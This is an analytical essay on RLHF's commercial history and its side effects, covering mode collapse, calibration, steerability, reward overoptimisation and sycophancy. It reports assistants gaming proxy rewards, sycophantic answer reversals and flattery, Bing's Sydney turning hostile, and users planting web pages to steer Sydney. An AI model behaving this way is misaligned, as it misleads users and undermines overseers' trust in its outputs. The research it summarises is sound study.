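| Unclear | Other (3.5%) | 3.5% |

The grouping is rough, because a generated product description can contain a false claim that the user misses, and someone who asks a question may already know enough to spot a wrong answer. Even so, more than half the prompts were for tasks where the user could reject most of what the model wrote and still benefit.

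The table undercounts large-scale use because it leaves out customers' finished products, and because Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and kept at most 200 from any one user. If a company had put the same instructions in front of 50,000 support tickets, these rules would have reduced them to very few prompts, even if its traffic had been eligible. Shares measured by text or money could therefore be very different from those in the table.

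The data may also be skewed by selection, because people learn what a model is bad at and stop asking for it. If a bank tried using GPT-3 to answer customers and gave up because it made too many mistakes, the data would not include the prompts the bank would otherwise have sent. The large share of creative work may therefore show that unreliability had driven other uses away, rather than that customers had little need for reliability. The prompts came from users of an early InstructGPT, so they are even weaker evidence about the tasks that people had given up on with the original GPT-3.

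### What became the default in January 2022

When OpenAI made its instruction-following models the default on its API, it treated how easily a model could be directed as more important than academic test scores. Jan Leike of OpenAI told Fortune that reviewers and beta customers much preferred InstructGPT's responses, although it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, argued that this was unsurprising, because most businesses want a safe and trustworthy model once its performance is good enough. That is a journalist's judgement, but OpenAI's choice of default is consistent with it.

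Customers could still choose GPT-3. OpenAI later replaced the original base models with newer ones, so some demand for base models remained. On its page for one of the replacements, *davinci-002*, OpenAI describes the model as not trained to follow instructions and says that most customers should use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead.

OpenAI had not trained the models on sale in quite the way it announced, so the new default can't simply be counted as RLHF's first commercial success. An index of models that OpenAI published later in 2022 listed text-davinci-001, the instruction-following GPT-3 of that period, and its successor text-davinci-002 under a method called FeedME. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* summarises FeedME as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

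FeedME trains a model to imitate outputs that people rated highly, without reinforcement learning against a reward model. Some people still call this RLHF, because it also rewards the model for good answers. Under the narrower definition, the instruction-following models that OpenAI's customers used for most of 2022 were not products of RLHF, so businesses could already buy much of the improvement over GPT-3 without it.

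Many outside observers assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model and attributed its behaviour to RLHF, until OpenAI's index showed otherwise.

### ChatGPT's first two months

UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. It averaged about 13 million visitors a day that month, more than twice as many as in December, according to traffic data from Similarweb. The analysts said they could not recall any consumer internet application growing faster in 20 years.

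These are outside estimates of use, and ChatGPT was free, so they show demand rather than revenue. The API had offered models that followed instructions for nearly two years, the later ones built on GPT-3.5, but none had drawn nearly as many people. AI researchers soon disagreed about whether ChatGPT's training explained the difference.

### The dispute over RLHF's share

In January 2023, a researcher who had led RLHF work at OpenAI until the start of 2021 published a defence of that work. Some people concerned about AI risk had argued that RLHF hastened the arrival of dangerous AI systems by making AI more useful and profitable. He replied that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' income. He thought imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that developers had other ways to fix the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more in future, but expected other people to have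 developed it by then anyway.

A critic found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so it deserved credit for most of ChatGPT's success. He also argued that demonstrations give a developer less control than RLHF. He thought it would be much harder to use demonstrations to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

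The claim that RLHF was roughly the only difference is wrong, because OpenAI had also changed the base model and the demonstrations. According to the researcher, OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, whereas the API was for developers, and had made ChatGPT far easier to try. He also thought that few people had realised how good GPT-3 already was, let alone its successors, so ChatGPT corrected an underestimate that had been growing for two years. He believed that a model trained only by imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

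The critic and the researcher were partly answering different questions, because the critic compared ChatGPT with a model that had no training to follow instructions and the researcher compared it with one trained on good demonstrations. Human feedback can matter a great deal in the first comparison even if reinforcement learning adds little in the second.

They also disagreed about whether RLHF would have arrived without its early proponents. The researcher thought somebody would have developed it once it was commercially useful, and that the head of the team he believed had built ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up such a process in the year and a half after GPT-3, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had largely built. Their disagreement matters for whether the early work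 sped up AI, but not for how much RLHF improved ChatGPT.

The critic estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. The researcher called the $10 billion unreasonable until he learned that the critic was counting all spending on AI in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. The critic guessed that total at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. The researcher said he could probably agree to that for ChatGPT as a whole. Neither had measured anything, and they still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF.

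### Average answers and rare disasters

Another participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones. If so, tests of average quality would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company's decision to release a product depends heavily on how bad the product's worst answers might be.

Because scandalous replies are rare, two chatbots could look equally good in a company's tests even if the company could afford only one of them. Suppose their answers are equally good on average, but one produces a scandalous reply once in 10,000 answers and the other once in a million. If each scandal costs the company $100,000, scandals cost an average of $10 per answer for the first chatbot and 10 cents for the second. A test with 1,000 questions would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one scandalous reply from the first chatbot.

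The participants had no data on whether RLHF produces a difference of this kind. The effect also depends on how the model is used. One participant usually asked ChatGPT for five answers and kept the best, so he cared more about the quality of the best answer than of the worst. The copywriter worked in a similar way, and a cheaper form of training could be good enough for people who do this.

### The chat window

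A third view was that ChatGPT took off mostly because of its interface. Anyone could open a web page and talk to it for free, while the Playground was meant for developers. One supporter of this view guessed that a chatbot built with imitation, careful prompting and other improvised methods would have impressed a journalist or an investor just as much.

Users of both kinds of model disagreed. One had tried several times to get interesting dialogue from text-davinci-002, including in small Turing tests, and found it unimpressive. On the day ChatGPT was released, he felt it was clearly better at conversation. Another, who had worked with OpenAI's API models most days for a year, found that the big improvement came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. The improvement from there to text-davinci-003 was much less clear to him. These are single users' impressions, but they are compatible,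 because the first user was judging conversation, which ChatGPT's trainers had written examples of, while the second was thinking of his own tasks.

The products that OpenAI released leave the interface and the training hard to separate:

| Training | API and Playground | Free chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Selected demonstrations and outputs | text-davinci-002, available for most of 2022 | No OpenAI product |
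| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT | ChatGPT |

OpenAI didn't offer text-davinci-002 in a free chat window in the summer of 2022, so we don't know how popular the interface would have been without reinforcement learning. The opposite case, reinforcement learning without the free chat window, is only slightly more informative, because text-davinci-003 was out for only a few days before ChatGPT replaced it in the news.

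Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, looked to some participants like a product that had succeeded without RLHF. It had impressed many users and seemed to rely mainly on prompts and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue. But the participants were inferring its methods from the outside, and one noted that the company might have used RLHF as well.

### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

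Comparing these two models is the closest thing to a test of RLHF as a product. Both were GPT-3.5 models that followed instructions, and customers used them through the same API. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that OpenAI trained the first with FeedME and the second with RLHF. The researcher who had led RLHF work at OpenAI said the comparisons he had seen between them showed real but modest differences.

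His view predicts a modest difference, but several other things could have enlarged or reduced it. OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so two models could differ in their data as well as in method. The later model might have had more or better demonstrations. It had also learned from demonstrations before the reinforcement learning began, so the comparison tests what RLHF adds to imitation, not how well RLHF would work as a replacement for it.

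Human preferences had already shaped text-davinci-002, because it had learned partly from model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. If raters' choices are the most valuable part of RLHF, FeedME would have captured some of that value, and a small gap between the models would understate what human feedback was worth. A small gap would still be good evidence that the reinforcement-learning step did not explain most of ChatGPT's success.

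The comparison with the original GPT-3 is worse because users who moved from davinci, the base GPT-3 model, to text-davinci-002 got a stronger base model and instruction training at the same time. The large improvement they noticed cannot show how much each contributed.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users found that it called itself Sydney and could become hostile or get stuck repeating itself. An outside commentator suggested that Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts without OpenAI's RLHF process. The critic in the ChatGPT dispute argued that, if this was right, Sydney was evidence for his side, because it showed the difference between a chatbot that a company could sell and one that it could not. People had also tried hard to provoke ChatGPT, with much less disastrous results.

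However, the argument depended on a guess about Sydney's training, and Sydney was a poor comparison for ChatGPT even if the guess was correct. Sydney could search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find to steer its behaviour. ChatGPT could not be steered this way at the time. The two chatbots also had different base models, since Microsoft said in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4.

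The repetition suggests that Microsoft might have done a poor job. One participant pointed out that two models trained without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's dialogue model LaMDA, did not repeat themselves this way. Good demonstrations could apparently prevent at least that fault. The critic accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its errors would still be much worse than ChatGPT's. Outsiders could not have settled the bet without knowing how Microsoft had trained the model.

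### Why later revenue cannot settle the question

OpenAI's income since 2022 is an even weaker guide to the value of RLHF, because customers are also paying for many other changes to its products. OpenAI has built later models on more capable base models and trained them with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. These models can also search the web and use other software.

Dividing the credit would be difficult even with perfect records, because the parts increase one another's value. Suppose a company would earn $1 million from a weak base model without instruction training, $2 million from a stronger base model without it, $3 million from the weak model with it, and $12 million from the stronger model with it.

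Training adds $2 million to the weak model's revenue and $10 million to the strong one's. The stronger base model adds $1 million without training and $9 million with it. If we credit each with the revenue the company would lose without it, the credits add up to $19 million, although the company's revenue rose by only $11 million. So two people can agree on every fact about the company while one credits training with $10 million and the other with $2 million.

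The figure for training is also smaller if the alternative is a cheaper training method rather than no training. If demonstrations alone would have brought the stronger model to $10 million, then RLHF added $2 million to what the company could have earned without it. Nobody has published an estimate of what ChatGPT would have earned with demonstrations alone.

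## What was lost in variety, calibration and steerability

In November 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay about text-davinci-002. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates its outputs on a few answers when many would be acceptable. When janus asked text-davinci-002 for a random number between 0 and 100, it answered 97 far more often than any other number. The original GPT-3 also produced some numbers more often than others, but its answers were spread much more widely.

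janus first blamed RLHF, but later corrected the essay because text-davinci-002 had been trained to imitate demonstrations and highly rated outputs, without reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, replied that such training was intended to lower entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities. Training a model to give its best answer makes it give other answers less often. This helps when someone asks for the capital of France, but not when someone asks for a random number.

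*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuned (SFT) and RLHF versions of the same models on summarising and following instructions. The RLHF versions performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but their answers to the same prompt varied much less. So reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output further than SFT does, although text-davinci-002 shows that output can collapse into little variety even without it.

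### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

Part of the explanation is the formula for the ideal policy under RLHF, which multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers and about 62% of raters prefer the first, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. With β at 0.1, the odds of the first answer rise by a factor of about 148. The model then gives that answer 99.3% of the time, although about 38% of raters prefer the other.

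GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual training objective is itself at fault, because even optimizing it perfectly would often end in collapse. They describe a β (the weight on the KL penalty) of 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of only 0.1 between two answers multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by about 2.6 × 10⁴³.

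If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the starting model. This is usually the case in mathematics, where every correct answer earns the same reward. If the starting model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the ideal policy does too, whatever the value of β.

When the better answer is also the rarer one, β determines which one the model ends up favouring. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer with a reward of 0.75 starts out nearly seven times as likely as an answer with a reward of 1. The two end up equally likely only if β is about 0.13. If β is larger, the model favours the common answer, and if β is much smaller, it gives the better answer almost every time.

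*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that any answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both follow from the same formula. An answer with odds of 10⁴³ to 1 against it still has a probability above zero, though in practice no user will see it.

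GX-Chen and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave both numbers the same reward. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula predicts that the starting odds would survive training, so unless the model already wrote 1 nearly every time, something else must have narrowed its output further.

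Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) suggest what that might be in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. A model produces its common answers more often during training, so they get more reinforcement than rare answers with the same reward. In a simplified setting, they show that the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

$$p_1 a_1 - p_2 a_2$$

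where p is an answer's current probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the model's average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the other 40% of answers are wrong. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.6, so a is 0.4 for both correct answers and the rate is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. The more common answer pulls ahead. Once only 1% of answers are wrong and the correct ones have 66% and 33%, the rate falls to about 0.003, so most of the drift happens while the model is still making mistakes.

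Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable regardless of the KL penalty. This seems too strong, since their derivation contains no penalty. With one added, the optimal policy keeps the starting model's odds between equally rewarded answers, though real training may stop well before reaching that policy.

Both groups propose changing the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give rare good answers just enough extra reward to offset the higher starting probability of common ones. In the test with two numbers, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The method did less for open-ended requests to a small chat model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 4.1 or 4.6 with the two versions of the new method. The average difference in meaning between answers was lower in every trained version than in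 the starting model, and the new method did no better on this measure than the old ones.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the model has recently produced that outcome. This is straightforward when the outcome is a number or a molecule, but with short stories, someone would first have to decide when two count as the same.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The formula explains how training enlarges a preference, but not why raters would prefer one good joke to another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that feels familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the reward into an answer's real usefulness, u, and a bonus for familiarity, which they measure by the base model's probability for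 the answer:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

With this reward, the ideal policy raises every starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose a base model can produce five equally good jokes about coffee. The table shows how their probabilities change at two invented values of that power.

| Joke | Base model | Power of 3 | Power of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 49% | 85% |
| B | 25% | 28% | 14% |
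| C | 20% | 15% | 1.5% |
| D | 15% | 6% | 0.1% |
| E | 10% | 2% | Almost 0 |

A slight preference for the familiar is enough to make raters choose joke A, even if no rater finds it funnier than the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this taste using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

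This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias, because familiar phrasing may be clearer and clarity is part of helpfulness. The estimates also use the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they do not show how strong the sharpening would be in practice.

If the account is right, it could help explain why text-davinci-002 collapsed without reinforcement learning. The model learned to imitate highly rated outputs, and raters' preference for familiar text could have influenced which outputs those were.

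### Which stage of training narrows the output

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety at each stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. All the copies had 7 billion parameters and came from the same base model. For each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, they drew 16 outputs and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

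The Think models reason at length before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models went through only the reinforcement learning. The table shows each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
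| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the training data. The Think models learned from 2.3 million worked examples written by only two other AI models. The Instruct models started from the Think model after SFT, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the variety. DPO then removed much of that gain. Both lines ended with almost the same variety, so broader data seems to have delayed the loss more than it reduced it.

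The results do not show how much variety classic RLHF removes, because none of these models were trained with it. Their reinforcement learning used no human preferences and no KL penalty. But the results do show that some of the loss comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

The stories show the trade-off between judged quality and variety most clearly. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, chose the fully trained models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the base model's 16 stories for a prompt had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different stories, while the trained models' 16 had only as much as about 2.6. The Think model's wording became more varied while its plots became more alike, so a check for repeated phrases would have missed the loss of variety in its plots.

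A judge who compares two stories at a time can't tell whether the winner keeps writing the same story. Similarly, the contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT compared answers to one prompt and never saw how often the model gave each of them. Ordinary preference data therefore does little to train a reward model to favor variety.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct outputs. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the loss had come from getting rid of wrong programs. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format.

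### Larger models and other companies' models

A larger model is trained on more text and can imitate more kinds of writer, so its answers might be expected to vary more. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, using pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled every story's main character, location, genre and five other features, and the researchers measured how widely the labels varied.

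Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues credit NoveltyBench, a 2025 test of whether models can give several different good answers, with finding this pattern first. They add that it mostly persists when the prompt asks for several different stories at once, although variety in the Llama models then stayed about the same as model size increased, instead of falling.

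Their explanation is that a larger model fits its fine-tuning data more closely, so if the examples contain a narrow range of stories, it learns that range better. In their own training runs, more fine-tuning examples also led to less variety.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on open-ended requests from real users and found that a single model repeats itself, and that models from different developers often produce strikingly similar answers. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers described it as a river or a weaver. A user who asks a second assistant for a fresh idea may therefore get much the same idea.

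In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) looked for tasks on which this makes an assistant worse than its base model. They found several, including picking random numbers and playing games such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Their tuned models picked the number 7 too often. The tuned models also wrote more pleasant poems, while the base models wrote more original ones. This seems consistent with the Olmo results, since a judge asked for the better story may well choose the more pleasant one.

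### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% should be correct. Next-token training encourages calibration because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Training for reward can undo this calibration while making the model more accurate. Suppose answer A to a certain kind of question is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that gives A and B in those proportions will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always gives A will be right 70% of the time, so it gets more reward. But its probability for A is now close to 100%, and someone who reads that number as confidence will greatly overestimate how often A is right.

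In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training. The average gap between the two was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after post-training. The comparison covers one model and one kind of question, so it does not show how well later models are calibrated.

Agreement among several answers is another way to judge confidence. If 15 of 16 independent answers agree, a user has some reason to trust them. In later tests by Karouzos and colleagues, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 percentage points, but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but its answers were also so alike that the extra 15 added almost no information.

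On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, taking each model's most common answer lowered accuracy for every model. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models settle confidently on the misconception. Since voting hurt the base model too, post-training can't be the only cause. But a user gets no warning when a model repeats a mistake 16 times out of 16, whereas a more varied model might give conflicting answers.

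A developer can sometimes correct overconfidence without retraining. For example, if training has squared a model's odds, odds of 4 to 1 (80% confidence) will have become 16 to 1 (94%), and taking the square root restores the original confidence. This works only if training has distorted the odds by a similar amount on different questions, and only for someone who can see the probabilities. A person using a chat window sees only the generated text, and if the assistant writes that it is 90% sure, that figure may match neither its internal probabilities nor its accuracy.

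### Steerability

A model is steerable if a prompt can still move it to another voice or viewpoint. It was hard to get a base model to adopt a particular character and keep it. An assistant has the opposite problem, because it has a strong default character that some users complain suits many tasks badly. The assistant may make a villain in a story too considerate, or soften a review that was supposed to be harsh. The problem is much more serious if the user can't correct it with a sentence of instruction.

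In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can cause this second problem. They used questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, point to different but reasonable actions. For each of six such pairs, they trained one copy of a model towards each value. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4.

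With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, as intended, but they also became harder to steer. At first they would follow an instruction to answer by either value. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side whichever value the prompt told them to apply. RLHF and DPO had the same effect, and it was stronger with a weaker KL penalty. The loss of steerability appeared later in training when the models answered in their own words, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

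Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were refusing the instruction or could no longer tell which answer it called for. They gave the models a description of a value and asked which of two actions expressed it. The models also failed this test on most of the questions where steering had failed, so refusal explained only a small part of the problem.

The lost steerability was fairly easy to restore. A short round of training to recognise answers from each value system raised Llama-3.1's steerability from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the model mostly kept its trained default. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught it both value systems from scratch, so it had probably kept the knowledge but lost access to it. However, the recognition questions and steering prompts had similar wording, so the recovery may be weaker in other settings.

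The experiment shows what one-sided training can do. Developers usually train for many aims at once, so it does not show what commercial assistants have lost. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training when the experiment began, and it was still highly steerable on these questions. Ordinary post-training had evidently not destroyed its ability to take either side when the prompt specified which. These tests do not cover the voice in a long story, which is harder to specify in a sentence.

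### When variety matters, and how to get some back

Consistent answers are an advantage in a support bot that handles refund questions. Lost variety matters more to a copywriter who reads a model's slogans until she finds a good one. If 15% of the slogans are good and ten drafts are independent, she has an 80% chance of finding at least one. If a better model makes 30% of its slogans good, but its ten drafts amount to only two different ideas, her chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, even though each draft is twice as likely to be good.

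The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues compared three requests on commercial and open models: one answer at a time, a list of five, and five answers each with a stated probability. They call the last one verbalized sampling. The scores below measure how much the answers differ in meaning, averaged over the models, out of a maximum of 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
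|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

For all three kinds of writing, asking for a list produced more than half of the total gain. People who compared pairs of outputs agreed that the version with probabilities was the most varied, though for jokes it barely beat the plain list. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method recovers about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

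*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from the probabilities in a test on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o only listed answers, its first 50 covered 89.8% of the possibilities, and adding probabilities lowered this to 84.3%. With a small Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage by about one percentage point. The useful part of the method may therefore be the list, which lets the model see what it has already written and avoid repeating it.

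When a company uses one model's output to train another, repetition in that output can make the second model worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems, another model solved them, and the researchers fine-tuned small base models on the results. Before this training, one of the small models, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 40.7% on three mathematics tests. Training on problems that GPT-4.1 had written one at a time lowered its average to 34.5%. Training on problems written in lists raised it to 42.1%, and training on problems written in lists with probabilities raised it to 45.5%.

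Raising the temperature is less effective. In Springer and colleagues' tests on stories, higher temperatures made ordinary fine-tuned models write worse, and after a point stopped adding variety. Turning off the Olmo Think models' reasoning did not restore variety either, and it made their answers to difficult questions much less accurate.

Springer and colleagues got a better result by changing pretraining as well as fine-tuning. In pretraining, they put short labels before each passage, describing features such as its topic, location and characters. In fine-tuning, they trained the model to write answers that fit the labels, but not to choose the labels. When it answers a user, the model first writes its own labels, with nearly the range it learned in pretraining, and then writes an answer to match. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between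 ordinary SFT and the base model, and scores on standard tests hardly changed.

The method has only been tried on small models, and a developer can't add it afterwards, because most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers used the labels only in fine-tuning. Some of the variety may also come from stories that make less sense. One sample story moves from a soaring crime rate to a decline in "the medical field" within a sentence.

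These remedies are least useful where many people each ask for one answer. A novelist can request 20 plots and reject 19, but someone who asks an assistant for advice about a family dispute will probably read one reply. If the assistant favours the same side for everyone, each reply may be reasonable while millions of people hear only that side. Dierking and colleagues propose penalising the model when its answers depart from a target mix of viewpoints, though the developer would still have to decide what that mix should be. In two preliminary tests, this moved the mix closer to the target on one pair of values, but the model learned to favour one side of another pair.

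## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please raters

A reward model predicts which answer a rater would choose. Raters sometimes choose a wrong answer because it is well written or repeats something they already believe, and RLHF then trains the model to give more answers like it. Even if every rater chose well, the reward model would only approximate their judgement, and training would favour answers that the reward model overrates along with the good ones.

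### Real quality rises, then falls

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before real quality falls. Measuring this with people would have taken many ratings, so they used InstructGPT's reward model instead, as a "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to compare the answers in 100,000 pairs, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the results. They then trained language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

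As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, even while the proxy score was still rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly further movement spoils it. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in most of these runs.) The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at

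$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Beyond d*, more training makes the answers worse. At about 2.7 times d*, the model has returned to its original quality. Gao and colleagues found that α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β fell as the proxy got larger. The table uses invented values, with α = 1.

| KL divergence from the starting model | True gain, small proxy (β = 0.5) | True gain, larger proxy (β = 0.4) |
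|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 1.54 |
| 100 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

A developer who sees only the proxy score has no sign that the peak has passed.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then means, on average, half a point more true quality, so choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality.

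The KL penalty is meant to keep the model away from such answers. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but didn't make the model any better at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new comparisons as the model changes should help more, because the reward model is then trained on the answers the language model now writes. If a developer covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the table's example with the small proxy, two stages would raise the gain at a divergence of 20 from 1.12 to 2.67. This assumes that α and β stay the same in each stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

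### How much optimisation the data can support

Proxies that had learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more data helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of those answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain can't exceed

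$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm appears because the comparisons give information about only a limited number of answers, and the best of n random draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. If p is 1%, then 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.5. Ten times the data raises the maximum gain by about 14%, and the divergence worth allowing only from about 7.6 to 9.9.

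Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. They optimised by choosing among sampled answers or reweighting them, so the results are less direct evidence about training with PPO.

They also cite studies in which quality rose and then fell under DPO, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem. In other studies they cite, combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers cautiously reduced it. All these methods help a model match the gold scores, but in practice those scores come from people, who can be wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their experiment.

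### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2). GPT-4 was the most resistant. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user misattributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, they discussed it as Plath's, though they could name the real author when asked.

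Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters had encouraged this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the human ratings that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers used the labels to fit a statistical model of the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although they also preferred truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

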